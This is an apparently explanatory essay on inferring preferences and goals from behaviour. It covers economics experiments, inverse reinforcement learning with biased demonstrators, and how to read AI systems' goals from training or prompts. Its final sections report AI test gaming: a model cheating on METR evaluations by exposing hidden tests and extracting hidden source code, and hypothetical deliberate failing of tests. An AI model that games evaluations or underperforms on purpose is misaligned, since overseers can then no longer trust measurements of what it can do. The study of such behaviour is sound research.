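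Here is how responding too little could look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose an experimenter pays everything today but reduces $100 by 10 percent for each of a number of steps. After one step the payment is $90, and after twelve it is $28.24. A participant who finds this hard to judge moves a third of the way from the right answer towards $50:

| Steps | Correct value | Her value | Apparent discount per step |
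|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.00 | $76.67 | 23% |
| 12 | $28.24 | $35.49 | 8% |

If the steps had been months of waiting, an economist would say she was very impatient about the first month and much less impatient about the rest. But she isn't waiting for anything here, and the real reduction is always 10 percent.

This affects the earlier suggestion that an observer could use Alice's choices between sums of money to interpret her walk. If the pattern in those choices came from rough guesses about large and small delays, he would overestimate how strongly she is drawn to whatever is close at hand, and be too quick to conclude that she preferred the café and gave in to temptation. But the experiments ask people to evaluate amounts of money on paper or a screen, which provides little evidence about whether they feel tempted when they can smell doughnuts. Someone who regrets every cigarette isn't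 necessarily miscalculating.

Choices without delay need the same checks as lotteries without risk. If a participant assumes that a reduced payment is a delayed one, her choices will reflect her impatience, just as they will reflect her attitude to risk if she assumes that the computer will open one box.

### Two causes for one pattern

Even with perfect instructions, an error in the riskless task and an unusual valuation in the risky one could have separate causes. Suppose someone values a lottery with 90 full boxes at $19, and also values the mirror with 90 full boxes at $19. What her lottery valuation shows about her depends on how she arrived at her mirror valuation.

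| Why she valued the mirror at $19 | What her $19 for the lottery then shows |
|---|---|
| She thought the computer would open one box | Perhaps her real attitude to risk |
| She made a rough guess, as she did for the lottery | Little about her attitude to risk |
| She made a rough guess, but had thought carefully about the lottery | Perhaps her real attitude to risk, which happens to give the same figure |

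The opposite result is not conclusive either. If she values the mirror correctly at $22.50 and the lottery at $19, part of the $3.50 difference could be an error that only appears when there is risk, rather than an amount she would pay to avoid it. She could value the mirror by arithmetic alone. To value the lottery, she also had to work out how much she minds a one in ten chance of getting nothing, which Oprea points out may itself be difficult. He cites experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid for objects of uncertain value. The rate of overbidding was 20 percentage points lower when the objects were worth their average value for certain.

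Experimenters could better separate these explanations by asking people what the boxes might pay after each valuation, to check what they understood when they chose. A participant who answers "$22.50, for certain" and still accepts $19 for the mirror has understood the rule, so her error must have another cause. The study of the endowment effect similarly used a known value to identify people who understood the procedure before interpreting their decisions about a mug.

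Telling people the average value of the boxes would be less useful. Oprea expects this to remove most errors in valuing mirrors, because the average is the correct answer. He cites several studies in which it made little difference to how people valued lotteries. We would expect that result if people dislike risk, but also if they find it hard to know how much they dislike it.

Experience may help distinguish mistakes from preferences. Oprea mentions studies in which uneven weighting of probabilities and the choices in the Allais paradox declined or disappeared as people gained experience. A settled preference should not fade after a few rounds. But someone who sees the results of many lotteries may start to think about their average over the whole session, which is a different question from what a single lottery is worth to her.

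An experimenter could also vary the amount of risk by degrees while leaving the boxes as they are. He could have the computer open one box at random, note the amount, close it again and repeat this several times, then pay the average. For 90 full boxes, the average payment is always $22.50, but its standard deviation falls as the number of openings rises:

| Boxes opened | Standard deviation of the payment |
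|---|---|
| 1 | $7.50 |
| 4 | $3.75 |
| 25 | $1.50 |

If a participant values the boxes at $19 because she dislikes risk, her valuation should rise towards $22.50 as the computer opens more of them. If she is guessing from the description, it should stay near $19. If she dislikes risk and also guesses badly, it should rise but level off below $22.50. The experimenter could then show her the series of valuations and ask, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their axioms, whether she wants to change any.

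## Whether biases measured under known goals hold elsewhere

Researchers who measure a bias under a known goal usually hope to use the measurement where the goal is unknown. If they know the reward function R and see the behaviour p(R), they can estimate the planner p. They can then watch the same person in a new setting and look for the reward function from which p would produce her behaviour there.

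Suppose a woman bids for a token that an experimenter will buy back for $30. She bids $36 after hearing the number 60 and $26 after hearing the number 10, so each number pulls her bid a fifth of the way from $30 towards it. Later she hears 60 again and bids $28 for a mug. If the number again pulls her bid a fifth of the way, the mug is worth $20 to her. But she knew what the token was worth and has only a rough idea of the mug's value, so the number may affect her more this time. If it pulls her bid a third of the way, the mug is worth $12 to her.

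The method works only if a person makes decisions about mugs, which she values by her own preferences, the same way she makes decisions about tokens, whose value the experimenter sets. Vernon Smith called this kind of condition parallelism. Improving the experiment cannot guarantee it, because it also depends on how people behave when the experimenter has not set their goal.

### Learning a planner from known rewards

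Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the method on simulated people. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant with that belief might delete her draft so that she can write it again.

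The simulated people, or demonstrators, moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and two were the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters that Evans and colleagues had modelled. A myopic one looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the chance of moving in the wrong direction, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these.

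For each demonstrator, the researchers took 7,000 grids with known rewards and trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from the rewards. They then kept the network fixed and, for 1,000 other grids, adjusted the rewards until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour. They scored the inferred rewards by planning perfectly for them and measuring how much true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

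They compared this with four alternatives. In the first two, the same kind of network learned from a perfect agent or a noisily rational one instead of from the demonstrator. In the third, the network first imitated a perfect agent, then adjusted to the demonstrator without seeing any known rewards. The fourth replaced the network with an exact calculation of optimal behaviour. The table shows the published scores averaged separately for the six noiseless and six noisy demonstrators.

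| Planner used to infer the rewards | Noiseless | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network started as optimal, no known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network assuming noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Exact planner assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

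Learning the planner gave the best average, but the exact planner did better on every noiseless demonstrator. For the perfect one, it reached 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. The network only approximates planning, which lowers its score. The exact planner also did well with biased demonstrators, because an observer who wrongly assumes a demonstrator is optimal can still learn which square is best if she eventually reaches it and stays there. He can then find his own way to it. A naive discounter usually reached the best square, and the exact planner scored 96.1 percent on her.

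Noise removed this advantage. The exact planner scored between 8.7 and 48.0 percent on four of the noisy demonstrators, but 83.4 percent on the myopic one and 92.1 percent on the underconfident one. The low scores probably arose because an optimal agent almost never takes a clearly worse action. An observer who assumes optimality must conclude that someone who regularly takes such actions either sees little difference between good and bad squares or wants something from the detours. The observer therefore changes the inferred rewards to explain actions that were only slips.

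Over all twelve demonstrators, the learned planner beat the exact one by more than 17 points. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion fits the results for the noiseless demonstrators, but people are rarely that consistent.

The benefit of knowing the rewards is less clear. It added only three points to the average score of a network that started by assuming near-optimal behaviour. Nearly all of this gain came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for which the score rose from about 76 to about 99 percent. For most of the other demonstrators, knowing 7,000 goals helped little more than assuming the demonstrator was fairly good at the task.

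Some assumption of this kind was essential, however. When the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned 2.6 percent of the maximum. Yet this version best predicted what demonstrators would do when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72 percent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 62 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Without anyone designing it, training had produced the kind of misleading pair of planner and rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, so someone who tests an inferred goal only by its predictions could easily choose the wrong program.

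This approach assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way whether or not the observer knows the goal. Each demonstrator used one planning method on all 8,000 grids, and the grids with known rewards were of the same kind as the others. The experiment therefore tests what an observer can infer when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for people. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

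### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer who does know a person's bias can learn more about that person's preferences than he would if the person had no bias. They modelled biases by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. This equation, the standard recipe for optimal planning, values each situation by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Replacing the best action with a random choice weighted towards better ones gives noisy rationality, shrinking the weight on the future gives myopia, and changing the probabilities of what happens next gives optimism or an illusion of control.

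In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, an observer who knew an agent's exact bias used Bayes' rule to update beliefs about its reward function. With enough behaviour to watch, the observer could learn more from a biased agent than from a perfect planner. This was true at some strength of every bias except one modelled on prospect theory.

A driving simulation shows how this happens. A driver has to merge into traffic, and she has one of four possible preferences, which differ in how much weight she puts on speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars whichever preference she has. If she plans only three steps ahead, she also merges when speed matters little to her, but when it matters a lot she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. The observer's average score corresponds to giving her true preference a probability of about 50 percent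 after watching the short-sighted driver, and 25 percent, the same as guessing, after watching the far-sighted one.

Random error can help for a similar reason. A noisily rational person picks the better of two options more reliably when the difference between them is large, so how often she errs indicates how strongly she prefers it. A perfectly rational person's choices wouldn't show this, because she would always pick the better option, however small the difference.

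Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about a rational person's reward function from her behaviour, but can determine an irrational person's completely. The proof does not show that human biases usually produce such cases. A bias can also hide what someone wants, as many of the more extreme settings did in the simulations.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Suppose a small reward lies nearby and a reward of 4 lies further off, and the observer thinks the small reward is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The person is too short-sighted to see the distant reward, so she takes the near one in either case, and an observer who knows this learns nothing from her choice. An observer who thinks she is noisily rational, with β equal to 1, expects her to take the near reward 50 percent of the time if it is worth 4 but only 5 percent of the time if it is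 worth 1. After one choice he is 91 percent sure that it is worth 4, and after two he is 99 percent sure, so if it is really worth 1, watching her has made his estimate worse.

Chan and colleagues found the same in their simulations, where an observer who treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than if he ignored her behaviour altogether. Knowing roughly what the bias was often removed much of the error. If he assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, his inferences were in many cases still better than under noisy rationality. They were also better when he mistook one form of myopia for another.

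This is encouraging for laboratory measurements. Someone may be short-sighted about both money and food, though to different degrees, in which case a rough correction would be better than none. The correction wouldn't help if she were short-sighted about food but patient about money.

The researchers used simulated people because they could not otherwise know the true reward function. If they asked real people what their reward function was, they would have to trust answers that might also be biased. Paying participants avoids this problem, but only in tasks where a payment can stand in for the goal.

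### Options the person never considered

An observer who knows someone's bias exactly can still misread her choice if he is wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

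In one simulation, the person considers only routes that end at a square called the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The program that infers her preferences treats the goal as one feature among several and models her as free to choose routes that avoid it. The only route that avoids the lava does not end at the goal, so she walks through lava. Because the program models her as having considered and rejected the safe route, its inferences about what she wants are badly wrong.

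Freedman and colleagues prove that a robot's errors about which options a person had cancel on average under two conditions. The person must choose the same thing from the real options as from those the robot assumes, and the robot must be as likely to add extra options as to miss real ones. The worst results came when only the robot had considered the best option and the person had options the robot lacked. In extreme cases, the robot could infer the opposite of the person's true preferences.

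In a laboratory, the experimenter usually lists the options and can check that participants have read them. The woman bidding for a token could hardly have overlooked it. So the planner measured from her bids would not include how she searches a supermarket shelf, even if the rest of the planner carried over.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human choice will be perfect, so the usefulness of a measured bias depends on how much small errors in the model distort the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this mathematically for an observer with unlimited data. They compare the planner the observer assumes with the one the person uses, and ask whether the same behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward function and the true one.

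A model of noisy rationality fitted under known goals often works elsewhere. The observer will correctly identify the best behaviour as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best one most often. If she chooses among three routes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, the reasons for her errors make no difference to which route he thinks best. To work out how she ranks every possible way of behaving, he needs her errors to follow the noisy-rational formula, and only his value of β can be wrong. If he assumes instead that she is perfectly optimal, she must make no errors at all.

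The biases worth measuring are those that can make the worse option the usual choice, as Alice's weakness for doughnuts can. An observer needs an exact account of these, but not of a bias that only makes people less reliable, because such people still choose the best action most often.

Both assumptions fail if the observer has the wrong discount rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that an arbitrarily small error here can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. The cause is the "potential" Φ, which can be added to the rewards without changing behaviour, provided that the discounting matches. Suppose the observer thinks she discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, and the true factor is 0.98. He regards a reward function R as interchangeable with

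R + 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Under her real discounting, these additions no longer cancel, leaving an extra 0.01 × Φ(next state) on every step. If Φ is 1,000 at some street corner, he may settle on a reward function that, under her discounting, adds 10 units every time she reaches the corner, which could outweigh everything she cares about.

They prove a similar result for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes. Small errors about behaviour can be just as serious, because people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. With β equal to 1, a person chooses an option 50.25 percent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than its alternative, and 49.75 percent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less.

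These are worst cases. The first requires the observer to choose a reward function with an enormous hidden potential over a plainer one. In the second, the person barely cares which option she gets, so confusing the two would lose her almost no reward. Skalse and Abate measure error without regard to the overall size of the rewards, so they count this confusion as total. They ignore size because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of behaviour unchanged. That is a good reason when the purpose is to reproduce her ranking, but a weaker one when it is to avoid mistakes that lose a lot of reward. They also say that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the bad results, as long as the true one remains among them.

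Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct a case in which the person's planner differs very slightly from the assumed one but the inferred reward is far from the truth. They do this by giving the person a peculiar bias at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which they regard as unlikely in practice. They show that a better guarantee holds under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has started to turn away from vanilla never turns back to it.

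Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the model's error, measured by how far its predicted action probabilities are from the real ones. Halving the guaranteed distance from the true reward therefore requires a model with a quarter of the error. The guarantee can be very loose. For a person with four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a true discount factor of 0.95, an observer who assumes 0.99 gets a limit of 640 on the model's error. That error could never be much above 200 anyway, so the limit does not narrow the possible range.

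Skalse and Abate object that the condition is obscure, and that the theory assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which observers seldom have. They add that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank behaviour in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues concede that simple problems can violate their condition, and leave the other two points to future work.

Their experiments are easier to interpret. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play and then tried to infer the pad's position from that play. The estimate was poor when they assumed near-perfect play, and it steadily improved as they mixed more of the real human behaviour into the model.

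The two groups are answering different questions. The Lunar Lander players' goal was a single number, the position of the pad, which can't contain a hidden potential. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows any reward function. A measured bias is therefore most useful to an observer who already knows roughly what kinds of thing a person might want. The Lunar Lander results also don't show that a bias carries over to other people or games, since the improved model came from the same people playing the same game. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could remove all error from such a model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

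### Whether a person is equally cautious everywhere

Psychologists have better evidence about real people in the case of risk. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 adults six tasks used to measure willingness to take risks. If the tasks all measure the same attitude, someone cautious in one should be cautious in the others.

A person's apparent caution changed from one task to the next, and so did their position relative to other people. The researchers also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but its parameters, such as the extra weight on losses, were no more consistent. The results varied partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. Accounting for several features of the tasks and participants that might have hidden a stable attitude did not eliminate the inconsistency. The researchers suggest that people may construct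 their attitude to risk when a task calls for it.

In a related 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about how willing people were to take risks, others were reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking, and the rest were tasks, usually with money at stake. Questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with behaviour in the tasks. But the questionnaire answers shared a good deal with one another and with the risky activities people reported, and what they shared was stable over six months.

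These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a planner from paid tasks. Economists normally trust choices with money at stake over questionnaire answers, but the questionnaires gave the more consistent picture of a person. The comparison favoured the questionnaires, though, because people also reported their own risky activities, and a person who likes to describe herself as bold may do so in both places.

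Suppose the correlation between people's loss aversion in two tasks is 0.2, and a woman's loss aversion in the first is two standard deviations above average. The best guess for her loss aversion in the second is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. A doctor adjusting the woman's answers about surgery for loss aversion would do almost as well using the average for everyone as using her result from the first task.

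Weak correlations between tasks are evidence against correcting for each person's measured bias, but correcting for the average bias may still be useful. Nearly everyone could show a bias in both tasks, even if different people show it most strongly in each. These studies also don't measure bias alone, because paying people doesn't determine how much risk they should take for the money. If Oprea is right that much apparent risk aversion comes from the difficulty of valuing a lottery, results may differ between tasks partly because the tasks are difficult in different ways.

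A more direct test would give participants induced values in several different tasks. One researcher would learn each person's biases from tasks where he knows the payments, then try to infer the payments in tasks where a colleague has hidden them. By gradually making the second set of tasks less like the first, they could find out how different the tasks can be before correcting for the measured biases makes the inferences less accurate than no correction. The test would still leave out goals that nobody can assign, such as the wish to give up smoking.

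### Taking psychology research as roughly true

Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* proposes a way to use this research without first building a formal model of each bias. He aims to give a machine as few normative assumptions as possible. If the machine already understands human concepts, he suggests, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat this as roughly true.

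The proposal relies on people's agreement about what counts as a mistake. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong takes this agreement as a sign that people use similar internal models of themselves and one another. A psychology paper puts such a model in writing. When researchers report that a random number biased people's bids, they record the bids and also make a judgement that a machine could not get from them, namely that the participants did not want to follow the number.

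A commenter asked Armstrong whether he, as an intelligence that understands human concepts, thought this procedure would give him the right assumptions. He said it would not, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches and thought it might be refined. Simulations by Chan and colleagues give this expectation some support, since a rough idea of the right bias was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality.

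The quality of the research varies by topic. A machine that accepted every reported bias would repeat the experimenters' mistakes about goals. Most of the studies that Hullman and colleagues assessed had not told participants enough to work out the best response. The machine would also classify a participant who picked the most informative cards in Wason's puzzle as illogical, and might then "correct" sensible curiosity in its users. It would overestimate anchoring if it learned from the most striking experiments and missed the later ones that found weak effects.

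On other questions, researchers disagree. Many economists treat an unusual weight on losses as part of what a person wants, while Oprea treats much of it as a mistake. Counting papers would favour the first view, which is older. The machine would need some way to judge the evidence, which "roughly true" does not provide. Even if psychologists agreed, their subjects might still disagree with them, as most of Slovic and Tversky's students did when they rejected an axiom that many researchers used to define a mistake.

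Most experiments report the average bias for one group of people in one task, often a choice between sums of money on a screen. A machine could reasonably start with that average when inferring a new person's preferences, but it should rely on it less as the setting becomes less like the experiment. Papers rarely specify how quickly that reliance should decrease.

Learning about biases from text may not be enough, because a machine must also apply what it has learned when it interprets a choice. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested were presumably trained on a lot of text about prospect theory, yet GPT-4o still overestimated how closely people follow average payoffs.

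A machine also need not pick one explanation of a disputed bias. For the woman who turned down the coin flip, a machine that had read both sides of the dispute would give some probability to loss aversion and some to her not having looked carefully at the bet. If it accepted the bet for her, she would gain money on average, but she might hate the risk. If it told her the average gain and asked again, it would do little harm under either explanation.

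## Taking an AI system's goal from its training or instructions

Developers know what they trained an AI system to do and what they told it to do, but they need some reason to think that the training or instructions set the system's goal. If they have one, they seem to be in the same position as Vernon Smith, who knew his traders' goals because he had set them. They can then treat any shortfall as a limit on the system's ability or a bias, and measure its size.

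### How reward differs from payment

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a formula scores what it did, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, but it works by changing the program, not by giving it something it already wants. Smith could motivate traders with cash because they wanted money before they came to the laboratory, whereas an untrained program has no such desire. Once training ends, usually nobody calculates the reward.

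A prompt is more like the instructions an experimenter reads aloud. It tells the system what to achieve but offers nothing in return, and whether the system follows it depends on earlier training. Smith's conditions for induced value therefore have only partial counterparts:

| Condition | Training reward | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation (more pay is always better) | Training favours high-scoring actions, but the finished system may not seek a high score | Holds only if training has made the system follow instructions |
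| Saliency (pay depends on actions in a way the participant understands) | The system may learn a different rule that earns the same scores | The prompt can state the rule, but often does so incompletely |
| Dominance (pay outweighs other motives) | Training may favour several things at once | Habits from training may compete with the prompt |
| Privacy (participants don't know one another's pay) | Rarely matters for a system working alone | Matters if the system can affect other systems |
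| Parallelism (laboratory results apply elsewhere) | New situations may differ from training | Prompts in everyday use may differ from test prompts |

The biggest gap concerns nonsatiation, which was safe to assume of Smith's traders but is the very thing in doubt for an AI system.

### A coin at the end of the level

An early experiment showed that a system trained on a clear reward can still learn a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally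 ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Someone who took the training reward as the agent's goal would have to say that it wanted the coin but was strongly biased towards moving right. It seems more natural to say that the agent was trying to go right and was good at it. Its behaviour on the training levels fits both accounts, because going to the end and going to the coin earned the same reward there.

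Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system earns little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. To make this precise, they ask whether the system's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed policy with no goal. They suggest that the probability of a path, given a reward function R, could be proportional to exp(R(path)). This is noisy rationality applied to whole paths, so the definition relies on the same kind of assumption as inverse planning.

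They calculated these probabilities only in a small grid world. For CoinRun, they watched the agent and proposed goals that fitted its behaviour, including "move right" and "move to the tall wall". Further tests favoured "move right" for the part of the agent that chooses actions. The part that predicts future reward had learned to respond to a location instead, so the two parts had different substitutes for the coin.

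The agent may not have had a goal in any rich sense. A player who ignores the coin will still often run into it. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level it jumped up and down forever with the coin to its left. The study's method for correcting the problem raised the figure to 65.42 percent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the internal state of its CoinRun agent did not represent the coin. If so, the agent never preferred the end of the level to the coin, and may simply have learned to keep moving right.

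The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But designers can remove such a coincidence from training only if they notice it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out some in which it had no real choice. Nobody can tell from the training reward whether the agent should have learned colour or shape, because the designers had never had to choose between them.

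Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can be given a goal in words. This removes some ambiguity, since a user can write "collect the coin, wherever it is". But the model learned to follow instructions in training, and it may also have learned other habits that affect how it responds to them.

### Measuring effort towards an assigned goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to know how fully language models use their abilities on a task they have been given. A low score could mean that a model can't do the task or that it isn't making full use of what it can do. To separate these, they tested each ability on its own, calculated how well the model would do if it used all of them, and compared this with its actual performance:

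goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

A model scores 1 if it used its abilities fully, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent. Suppose there are three blocks, 7, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. Towers built from two blocks chosen at random average 16 centimetres. When asked only for the height of a single block, the model measures it ten times and takes the average. If it did this for all three blocks, it would almost always find the best tower, at 17 centimetres. If it measures each block only once when building, its towers average about 16.8 centimetres, and its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 16)/(17 −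 16), or 0.8.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and the length of the text they had to process did not explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what it could do.

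Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. In the example, measuring each block once instead of ten times saves 27 measurements and shortens the tower by about 0.2 centimetres. If training had made the model treat each measurement as equivalent to losing a hundredth of a centimetre of height, measuring each block once would be the better choice of the two. The score would still be 0.8, and an observer who assumed that height was the model's only goal would call the model half-hearted.

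A competing goal can also raise the score. If the model measured a block only once even when measuring its height was the whole task, the researchers would estimate the model's ability as lower. Its 16.8-centimetre towers would then be as good as they expected, and it would score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less motivation than large ones, and the drop in measurements supports this assumption. But their method can't detect a habit that affects small and large tasks equally.

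*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats ability as a possible source of confusion. After testing what an agent could do, the researchers changed its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. They then tried to decode, from the network's internal activity, the agent's representation of where things were and the steps it planned. An agent that walks the wrong way may be heading sensibly for the place where it represents the goal. Decoding can help identify this kind of mistake, though researchers still have to propose a goal before they can say whether the agent's plan serves it.

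### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Another way to use an assigned goal is to ask whether a system misses it in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Here bias means the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, whatever the cause, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The table shows three models estimating a quantity whose true value is 100.

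| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 85 or 105, equally often | 95 | 25 | 100 | 0.8 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions tended to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

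Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion depends on the target. If the right answer in the table had been 95, the last two models would have swapped scores, although their behaviour would be the same. Variance can be calculated from the answers alone, but to calculate bias, somebody has to say what the system should have done. Hägele and colleagues recognise this, so they chose tasks with clear answers. They also divide bias into how far the system departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended.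 They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate when designers specify an objective badly.

A stable goal can also produce inconsistent answers. Suppose a system is trying to fail a test with four options per question. If it picks the same wrong option every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If it picks a wrong option at random each time, its error-incoherence is 1/3 on the Brier score, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used. A system that guesses at random among all four options scores 1/2. The system that varies its wrong answers therefore scores closer to the one that guesses than to the one that repeats the same wrong answer, even though it never answers correctly.

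*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is only a share, so a high value gives little reassurance about the consistent part of a system's behaviour, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. It also objects that the paper largely assumes that systems do not scheme against their developers. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion, since the main one shows only that longer reasoning and incoherence are correlated. The comparison within questions makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but a model may reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers.

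Even so, the results are useful evidence about the tasks in the study. When a model gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked the same question, there is little reason to look for a hidden goal behind any one answer. The same conclusion does not apply to tasks where a system could benefit from being unpredictable.

### Whether cheating counts as success

Sometimes an AI system gets the result a test rewards by a method the testers forbade. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in June when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, where cheating means exploiting faults in the test environment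 or using methods the task rules out. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
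| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

The way a researcher scores cheating can change the estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the researcher discards those attempts and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The researcher would conclude that its time horizon is below 20 hours in the first case, at 20 hours in the second and above 20 hours in the third.

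Counting cheating as success is reasonable if the model's goal was to pass the tests by any means, but the tests were meant to measure ordinary programming. METR usually counts it as failure, which is reasonable if the goal was to solve the problem within the rules. However, a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the problem honestly, so this treatment can mistake a choice of method for a lack of ability. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming either goal, but works well only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, and the model probably cheats more where honest work is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

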